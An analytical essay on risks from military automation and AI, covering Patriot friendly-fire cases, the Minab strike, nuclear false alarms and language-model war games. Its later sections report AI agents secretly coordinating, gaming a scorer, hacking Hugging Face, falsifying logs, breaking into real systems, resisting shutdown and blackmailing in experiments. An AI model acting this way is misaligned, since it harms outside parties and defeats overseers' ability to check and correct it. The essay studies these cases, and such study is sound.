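The Patriot, an American air defence system, tracks objects by radar, classifies them with software, and can fire either on its own or once an operator approves. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. Its identification signal did not work, and the Patriot's software classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained mainly to recognise threats, much less to spot false alarms, and their battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture. They approved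 the launch, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

In the accident on 2 April, a battery tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because Patriot radars close together were interfering with one another. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready" but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in an automatic mode, so making the launchers ready was enough to set them off. The missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

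A person was in the loop when the Patriot shot down the Tornado, but that did not prevent the mistake because the crew knew almost nothing except what was on their screens. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the war, while the Patriots faced nine ballistic missile attacks. Even a very reliable system will make some mistakes when there are thousands of friendly flights for every enemy attack.

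In October 2007 a computerised anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla. It swung round and fired along the line of neighbouring guns before anyone could stop it. Early press reports suggested a software fault, but the defence ministry later blamed a broken mechanical part. If the ministry was right, the accident is poor evidence about software, let alone AI. Either way, it shows that a fast-firing weapon can do all its damage before people have time to react.

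People also make such mistakes when the machine is working properly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but sailors under stress reported that it was descending towards them like an attacker. An automated system acting on that data might not have fired. These accidents therefore do not show that automated weapons make more mistakes than people do. The analysts' better argument is that machines make mistakes in a different pattern.

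### Why a whole fleet can fail at once

Scharre made this argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for CNAS. He started from the work of Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and concluded that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee, and tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. The loss of the F/A-18 fits this description. Interference created a false track, the automatic mode then turned an order to prepare into a launch, and the pilot would have survived if either had not happened.

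Testing finds many of these problems but not all. In 2007 a group of F-22s, then the most advanced fighters in the world, lost much of their navigation and communications when they crossed the International Date Line on the way to Japan. The pilots got home by following their tanker aircraft. This happened without anyone trying to make the F-22s fail, and in a war the enemy will look for situations that the testers missed.

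Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) note in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* that adding automated parts and fail-safes sometimes raises the total risk, because the system becomes more complicated and harder to understand, and people come to trust it too much.

Scharre then considers how much harm a faulty weapon could do before somebody corrects it. If a person approves each attack, a fault usually produces one bad shot, and the operator can then stop. An autonomous weapon may keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Every weapon of the same type has the same software, so all of them might do this at once.

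Machines that share software can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each face a confusing situation, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of shooting the wrong person. On average ten will, and there is almost no chance that more than thirty will. Now suppose 1,000 identical machines face the same situation, with a 1 percent chance that their shared software gets it wrong. The average is still ten wrongful shootings, but 99 times out of 100 there are none, and the other time all 1,000 machines shoot the wrong person. An army could use the machines for a long time and find them safer than soldiers, then have them all fail without warning.

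Real weapons would seldom all fail in the same way at once. Machines in different places operate in different conditions, so a fault that appears only in fog does not affect those in sunshine. Shared software also makes repairs easier, since one update can fix a whole fleet, while an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one. These are good reasons to expect most faults to stay small. But an enemy who discovers a fault can try to trigger it everywhere at once, and weapons that operate without a radio link cannot receive the update.

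Some organisations do run dangerous, complicated machinery with very few accidents. Scharre's examples include the US Navy's aircraft carriers and its submarine safety programme. Their crews practise constantly, notice small problems and improvise when something unexpected happens. An autonomous weapon on a mission has no such crew with it, and armies get little practice at real war. Scharre therefore sees a person who must approve attacks as a natural fail-safe, though, as the Tornado case shows, that person needs time and independent information.

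### Minab and the Chinese ship

The deadliest such failure of 2026 occurred on 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, when two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The strike did not involve an autonomous weapon. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The article summarises an investigation by Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen anonymous current and former American officials.

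The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017, and that by 2018 it had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool that had no connection to the main target database, according to Los Angeles Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Officials reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

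Planners used AI to turn this information into a list of targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the American command for the region used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through a platform called Maven. Maven, made by the data company Palantir, combines satellite images and other intelligence for planners. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials told Bloomberg some staff relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

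The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that nobody has shown that AI chose the school, and that the Pentagon had not released its full investigation. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that humans made the final decisions on what to attack and when. The database entry would have been just as wrong without AI, and staff using paper maps could have made the same mistake.

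The more plausible criticism of AI is that it sped up the strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Planners must have prepared many of these in advance, but officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time for final checks, and that the government had also cut staff who work on protecting civilians. Former officials quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) say that the AI systems mostly worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. One of these former officials, Steven Feldstein, thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of their strikes with victory.

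Keeping a human in the loop may therefore not be enough. People approved both the attack on Minab and the launch against the Tornado, but a person with little time and only an outdated file offers little protection against mistakes. More automation might have helped. The Decoder mentions a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a human, and after the attack Palantir built new tools to recheck the intelligence behind targets. People were still responsible for the strike, and a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime.

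AI had a more direct role in an incident that killed nobody. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN that an intelligence report circulated that spring had falsely claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, and the chatbot combined secret and public information into a false conclusion. The analyst did not notice the error and then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

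Commanders believed the report and prepared to board the ship. Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation. CNN's four sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon had made no official statement, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*. The headline is probably too strong. Boarding the ship would have caused a serious diplomatic crisis, but China would still have had to decide to fight over it.

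The formatting is the most worrying detail because it made the note look like any other intelligence report. A commander might have been suspicious of a strange claim in a rough note. The system did correct itself, though, partly because an operation at sea takes time to prepare. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common rules for catching them.

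### When opposing machines react to each other

If officials need time to catch mistakes, weapons that react within seconds are dangerous however rarely they fail. Two opposing systems might both work as designed and still start a battle that neither government wants.

In a hypothetical case, two countries patrol a disputed border with armed drones. One programs its drones to return fire and call for support. The other programs its drones to treat a sudden concentration of enemy drones as an attack and respond with a larger force. Both rules sound reasonable, and each army has tested its own drones thoroughly, but not against the other's software, which is secret. Then a sensor fails and one drone fires. If every exchange takes two seconds and doubles the number of drones involved, the number grows from one to more than a thousand in twenty seconds. An officer who needs a minute to understand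 what is happening will find the battle already over or spread.

Scharre has called this possibility a "flash war", after the "flash crash" on the American stock market on 6 May 2010. That afternoon the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9 percent, and regained most of the loss within minutes. American regulators traced the crash to a large automated sale of futures contracts in a nervous market. Trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another while other buyers withdrew. The comparison with war holds in some important ways, because rivals had built the programs separately and in secret, and most of them did what their owners intended, but the result was a crash that no owner wanted.

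A flash war would be harder to stop and to undo than the flash crash was. During the crash, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the main futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. In a war, no outside authority could pause both armies, and deaths could not be reversed.

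In other respects a flash war between drones would be easier to contain. Selling a share takes a fraction of a second and needs no fuel, but a drone has to fly to its target and soon runs out of ammunition. In the border example the doubling stops when no more drones are within reach. Governments can also decide afterwards that an incident was a mistake. Iran did not go to war with the United States over its airliner, even though 290 people died. A flash war could therefore kill many soldiers in a few minutes and still leave national leaders hours or days to stop. Cyber weapons do not have to travel or reload, so the comparison with trading programs fits them better.

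The danger is greatest when leaders believe they cannot wait, as when a government thinks enemy missiles are about to destroy its nuclear forces.

### Six routes to nuclear war

Maas and colleagues think the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons is much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than autonomous weapons alone. They define a global catastrophe as one million deaths across several regions, a lower threshold than the usual ten million, but still doubt that drone swarms will reach it soon, partly because someone would have to make so many drones. Enough nuclear weapons to kill that many people already exist. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. Some scientists calculate that smoke from 100 bombs dropped on cities would damage harvests so badly that two billion people could face starvation, although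 others dispute the climate models.

Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely. The most obvious is to let AI decide to launch, or to let it choose targets after a launch order without anyone checking them. The Soviet Union came close to this with Perimeter, a nuclear "dead hand". Once someone had switched it on in a crisis, it could retaliate semi-automatically if it lost contact with the Kremlin during an attack, though a few human operators remained. Some American commentators have called for an AI version, but senior American defence officials reject the idea, and Maas and colleagues found few states seriously interested in it. A shortage of images for training software to recognise nuclear targets is one of several technical obstacles. This route most resembles *The Terminator*, but at present it looks like one of the less likely of the six.

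AI can also put pressure on leaders. If it speeds up a conventional war, they have less time to check whether a report is true before they respond. Even if no AI is in use, a government that believes its enemy has very fast or very accurate AI may feel that it has to act quickly.

A third possibility is that AI fails in a system on which nuclear forces depend, such as the electricity grid, the computers that store intelligence, or the vehicles that carry warheads. Officials may keep AI out of the launch procedure but overlook these systems. The Minab school case is a non-nuclear example of the same weakness, since an error in a neglected database passed through the whole planning process.

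False information could mislead leaders in a crisis as well. Maas and colleagues are mostly concerned with deliberate deception, including "catalytic" escalation, in which a third party tries to make two other countries fight. The report about the Chinese ship shows that an analyst acting in good faith can also give a government false information about nuclear weapons during a war.

AI could also make it easier to hack nuclear command systems. An intruder might disable communications, or the defenders might misunderstand what the intruder is doing. Some countries use the same satellites and command centres for nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack meant to disrupt a conventional operation could look like preparation for a nuclear first strike. Investigators often need a long time to identify who is behind a cyberattack, and they might not have that time in a nuclear crisis. In 2023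 Maas and colleagues knew of no evidence that states were systematically using AI-enabled cyber weapons. That lack of evidence is less reassuring now that AI agents have broken out of their testing environments.

Finally, autonomous weapons could upset the balance between nuclear powers. Peace between these powers depends partly on each being able to retaliate after a surprise attack, often with missiles on submarines that the enemy cannot find. If cheap autonomous drones could follow those submarines, a government might believe it could destroy all of its rival's submarines in a surprise attack. The rival, fearing this, might strike first. Fear of falling behind could also lead governments to deploy AI before it is safe.

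In the submarine example, the drones work and both governments reason correctly from what they know. Better testing would not remove this danger, and might increase it by making the drones more reliable. A rule that only humans may order a nuclear launch would block the first route but do little about the others, which all change what those humans see, believe or fear.

Maas and colleagues call these scenarios hypothetical and do not estimate how likely they are. Nobody can estimate this with much confidence, because no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war. Such a war would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Maas and colleagues cite analyses in which humanity survives even if more than 90 percent of people die, although others think the survivors might never recover.

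### Why most nuclear alarms would be false

Even a very good warning system could not be trusted to act by itself. Suppose that a real nuclear attack comes on one day in 100,000, and that the system detects 99 percent of real attacks but gives one false alarm every 1,000 days. About 99 percent of its alarms would then be false.

Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, the system will on average face one real attack and give 0.99 genuine alarms and about 100 false ones. The chance that an alarm is genuine is therefore 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100), or about 1 percent. A machine that launched missiles at every alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake within about three years, on average.

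| Assumptions | Genuine alarms in 100,000 days | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| The system detects every real attack | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| One false alarm every 10,000 days | 0.99 | 10 | 9% |
| A crisis in which an attack comes on one day in 1,000 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Two independent systems must both give the alarm | 0.98 | 0.1 | 91% |

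Better detection makes almost no difference, because nearly all of the errors are false alarms. A second warning system helps greatly, but only if it is independent. Two systems that use the same software or database may make the same mistake, in which case the second adds nothing. Officials reviewed the Minab target several times, but against the same outdated record.

An attack is more likely in a crisis, so it is reasonable to take an alarm more seriously then. But on these figures, half of all alarms in a crisis would still be false, and they would come when leaders were most inclined to believe them.

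On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Relations with the United States were terrible, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm because he thought a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was right; the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

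Petrov's doubt was useful because it came from outside the warning system. He knew something about American strategy and the equipment's history, and he could ask the radar operators what they saw. The Patriot crew in 2003 had none of these advantages and only about a minute to decide. A programmer could have written a rule to ignore attacks with fewer than, say, fifty missiles, but only by anticipating the problem, and an enemy who learned of the rule could exploit it.

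The claim that Petrov saved the world may be an exaggeration, since he did not control any missiles. If he had reported the warning as genuine, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch, and they might have waited for the radar too. Petrov later said he had been far from certain that the alarm was false. Another officer might have trusted the computer, so the case supports involving people in the decision but does not show that they are reliable.

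### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Armed forces now use language models to help plan real operations, so it matters what these models would recommend in a crisis. In an early test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play the governments of eight invented countries over two simulated weeks. All five models escalated conflicts in at least some runs, often in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended with the use of nuclear weapons. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, and no sensible government would choose it as an adviser.

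In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and a more elaborate game. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced a move and privately chose its actual one, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war, which were presented as descriptions without numbers. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident. Only that side was informed of the accident.

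In 95 percent of the games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which covers alerts, threatening postures and demonstrations. This is not the same as using nuclear weapons against an enemy, which Payne counts separately for each model:

| Share of its games in which a model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
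| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threats of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are meant for use on the battlefield, while strategic weapons would strike the enemy's homeland. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the game's accident rule turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into full war. One of those choices was already a large nuclear campaign, which GPT-5.2 had described as strictly limited to military targets. The accidents led to full war because the models had already escalated so far that one more step was enough.

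Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. After a nuclear move of any kind, the opponent reduced its level of violence only 25 percent of the time. The models sometimes became less aggressive, but none ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and was so restrained that it lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75 percent of its games. Someone who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it was a cautious adviser. Payne concludes that safety tests need to vary the time pressure as well as the situation.

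Several limitations weigh against reading these results as a forecast. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and the 7 percent for Gemini is a single game. Payne admits that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios that had them. The instructions also gave the models roles, including a leader who liked taking risks. Unlike a real crisis, which both sides can lose, every game had a winner, so a model that made concessions might simply have been moving closer to losing a game it was supposed to win.

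Neither experiment had human players in the same games for comparison, and people also do reckless things in war games, where nobody dies. Payne regards the models' use of nuclear weapons as very high by historical standards, but those standards come from real crises. A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues offers a better comparison because it gave the same US–China crisis to language models and to national security experts. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive.

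The experiments also gave the models complete control, which no government is known to have done. In practice a model would more likely summarise the intelligence, list the options or recommend one, and a person would decide. The protection this gives depends on whether the person has the time and information to disagree. Petrov had both, but the officers who approved the attack on Minab apparently did not.

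## Do AI systems already act against their instructions?

The language models in Payne's war games made violent choices, but only from the list of options he gave them. The views described so far differ first on whether AI systems also break rules that people have set. Much more evidence on this question has emerged since July 2026.

People who mainly fear malfunction expect an AI system to fail as other machines do. They think it may violate a prohibition by accident, but won't recognise the prohibition as an obstacle and look for a way around it. People who fear a misaligned superintelligence expect a capable system to work around prohibitions deliberately and, because of instrumental convergence, to gather access and resources that nobody told it to gather. Both groups expect harm, so a harmful incident alone doesn't show which is right. It helps to know whether the system recognised the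 limit it crossed and what it was trying to achieve.

RAND's players had no way to find out why their fictional agents acted as they did. Investigators of real incidents can read an agent's chain of thought, the text in which current models write out their reasoning as they work. Saying that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something means only that it wrote this in its chain of thought and acted consistently with it. The chain of thought is good evidence but not proof, because it may leave out the real reason for a choice.

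### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. Its August technical report on what went wrong describes the test, ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. Each requires an agent to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The instructions said that getting the flag any other way would count as a failure. OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. It had also switched off the safeguards that its customers' models run with, to measure the models' full ability.

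Many of the tasks were probably impossible. They included 198 that no model has solved, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into in the prescribed way. OpenAI nevertheless launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could keep trying for days.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000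 messages and files in five days.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. They could have submitted it and passed, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would review the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had not solved the task as intended. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version did not have. One of them sent out hundreds of assignments to other agents, some of which recruited more.

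The attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, grew out of this project. About 700 agents took part between 11 and 13 July, running their own commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloading four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July but did not realise until the next day that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

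### What the agents were after

Published accounts differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and Fortune (2026) also says they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's data. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most were more interested in how the scorer worked. They had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 had a broader interest in login details and computing infrastructure. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely.

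Stealing an answer helps an agent with one task, but learning how to fool the scorer can let it pass every task, including the impossible ones. Fooling the scorer is more worrying because it targets the way people check the work. But both aims come from the test. The agents don't seem to have had any other reason to target Hugging Face, and nothing suggests hostility to the company. According to Fortune, Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

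The agents knew that the attack was off limits. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that decided hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task, and many agents wrote that it was not. One explained why it was going ahead anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began joined the attack.

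A few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another wanted to email a researcher for access to some data, and first asked the message board for permission. A third vetoed the email as unacceptable manipulation of a real person, although that agent had probably taken part in the hacking. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none did.

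The agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. At least a fifth of them showed clear interest in this, and about 7 percent managed it in small experiments. According to their reasoning, they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues found little sign that the agents meant to deceive people, apart from some misleading labels on material they planted at Hugging Face. OpenAI also found little sign of attempts to thwart human reviewers. It adds that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the records it gave the investigators. A person who relied on a falsified record would be deceived even if the agent only meant to deceive the scorer.

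The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI set the dates and the questions, and could remove confidential information from the report. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. About 5 percent of the attacking agents were copies of that model. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Nearly all the other attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not question because OpenAI had shut it down. The sequence of events is therefore better established than the agents' motives.

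### How training encouraged it

This behavior began before the attack. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that in May an agent that could not reach a file it needed had left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own.

Training strengthens whatever earns a reward, and some agents earned rewards by cheating. One agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and got credit for the copy. This sort of cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the research model, as did exploring systems unrelated to the task and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents.

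This is close to what Russell, Yudkowsky and Soares warned about. Nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that breaks into other companies' computers to pass a test, but the scoring rewarded steps in that direction. The computer security news site CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. That seems right, because OpenAI wanted to know how well the agents could hack under set conditions, while the agents pursued a passing score by any route they could find.

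The gap between those two aims is much smaller than the one in *AI 2027*. A model that cheats on tests has learned something its makers did not intend, but we can't tell from that what it would do with more power, or whether it has any settled goal beyond its current task.

OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to be persistent and cooperative, and both qualities made the problem worse. The longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to join the message board, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved. OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they carried the habit over to unapproved channels. A company can't simply remove these qualities in training, because customers want them.

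### Three break-ins by Claude

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Claude's task was again to hack its way to a hidden flag. Its instructions said that everything was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that helped run the tests. The instructions also put no limit on where Claude could look, so unlike OpenAI's agents, it was not breaking an explicit rule.

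The six runs involved three versions of Claude, and each reacted differently to signs that its target was real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. It did so in four runs, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In each run it eventually recognised that the company was real but continued the attack.

Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public website. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in its reasoning, the model noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. From then on, it interpreted everything it saw, including other people's computers installing the package, as part of the exercise.

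The third version, an internal test model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the company as real and unconnected with the exercise.

| System | What it had been told | What its reasoning said | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents | Use only the prescribed weakness | Often that the attack was out of scope | About 700 attacked |
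| Claude Opus 4.7 | This is a simulation | The company is real | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | This is a simulation | Perhaps real, then certainly simulated | Continued |
| Anthropic's test model | This is a simulation | The company is real | Stopped |

Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing "a goal of its own", and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. This explanation is mostly convincing for Mythos 5, which acted on a false belief that its instructions had encouraged, although Anthropic admits that the lengths the model went to should have made it reconsider. The explanation is weaker for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that the model kept going because it believed the real company was part of the challenge, but describes it reasoning this way in only two of the four runs.

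Claude broke into a real target in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That frequency depended largely on whether it came across a real target at all. It stopped by itself in one of the six runs, but six cases are far too few to give a reliable rate of stopping. Anthropic is hopeful because its newest model behaved best, though it warns that this was not a controlled comparison.

METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

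### Deception and shutdown in the laboratory

The incidents of 2026 were unplanned, so nobody controlled the conditions. Laboratory experiments can control them, but usually in contrived situations. The best-known experiments date from 2025 and used models that companies have since replaced, so the rates they measured are weak evidence about current systems.

By then, AI systems already commonly broke rules knowingly. METR (2025) found that models that cheated on its tests were aware that users did not want this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also broke rules knowingly, but they were new in working together and targeting somebody else's computers.

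Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let people switch them off. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), models worked through simple problems and received a warning that their computer would soon shut down. Several sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems, even when instructed not to interfere. This happened in 97 percent of runs with the worst combination of model and prompt wording.

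The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, examined the same kind of test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the resistance disappeared once they clearly told the model that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the task. This is good evidence that the model did not value its own survival very much. It is less reassuring about Russell's coffee argument, which applies even if a machine puts finishing its task first only when its instructions are ambiguous.

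*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, put models in charge of email at an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96 percent of runs. The scenario was artificial, and the researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. In another version, Claude blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it described the situation as real, but in only about 7 percent of those in which it described the situation as a test.

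If models behave better when they suspect a test, good test results are weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Models can also behave worse when they doubt that a situation is real. Mythos 5 did harm because it had decided that nothing around it was real. A model's behaviour in a suspected test probably depends on what it thinks the test is for.

Training can reduce such behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid secretly breaking rules. In their tests, its rate of secret rule-breaking fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, although part of the drop may have occurred because o3 more often detected that it was being tested. The attack on Hugging Face followed within a year, so success with one model in one set of tests had not solved the problem across OpenAI's models.

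### Is this what the theory predicts?

Defenders of the theory can fairly say that they described this kind of behaviour in advance. Omohundro's imaginary chess robot had a reason to break into computers to win more games. OpenAI's agents did so to pass a test, although nobody had told them to collect login details or take over servers. Some of the agents wrote that gaining general capabilities would be useful to the group, which is very close to Bostrom's point about resources.

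Other details fit less well. Dozens of agents ran experiments that could end their own runs so that the rest could learn about the scorer, which a system that cared only about its own score would not do. Many of them thought they had already spoiled their own chances and so had little to lose. Bostrom had also allowed that a program with many copies may have little reason to protect any one of them. But a theory that fits both self-protection and self-sacrifice doesn't predict much about either. Caring only about the score also doesn't explain why an agent in the middle of a hacking campaign would veto an email because it was unfair to the recipient.

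A lot of evidence supports the opposing view that these tests were badly configured. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages from other agents that misled them. The test was also a hacking exercise, so the agents were already looking for ways to break into systems. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software its customers' models have, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some preliminary experiments. The agents had no weapons and injured nobody.

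A hundredfold reduction is a large improvement, but companies run a great many agents. A hundredth of 700 is still seven, and one agent was enough to start the message board. Impossible tasks, broken tools and long missions are also common outside the laboratory, including in armies.

The larger problem with this view is that a bad configuration explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why they kept going after writing that they shouldn't. Anthropic's test model and Opus 4.7 also had open connections to the internet. The test model stopped when it understood where it was, but Opus 4.7 didn't stop. So models differ in what they do when people leave an opening by mistake, and that behavior is what the theory is about.

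The absence of hostility matters little, because a machine that is indifferent to people can still harm them, as the agents harmed Hugging Face.

It is harder to say whether the agents had lasting aims. Each agent's aim apparently ended with its run, and when Hugging Face cut off their access, some of those still running decided to wait. But the project did not depend on any one agent. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and more time. OpenAI had taken an earlier message board offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July with a clean system, but by the next day the agents were exchanging messages again. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access inside OpenAI. Notes and keys thus remained available after the agents that gathered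 them had stopped running, though every agent was still working on a task that people had set.

OpenAI's agents understood a prohibition and worked around it with considerable skill, so AI misbehavior can no longer be explained as malfunction alone. This was not a machine revolt, because the agents used no force against people and their goal came from a test that humans had written. It was also not a full loss of control, since people regained control within days of noticing the problem. The episode supports one important step in the argument about superintelligence, but it leaves open whether such systems would ever adopt goals incompatible with human survival.

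### What would settle it

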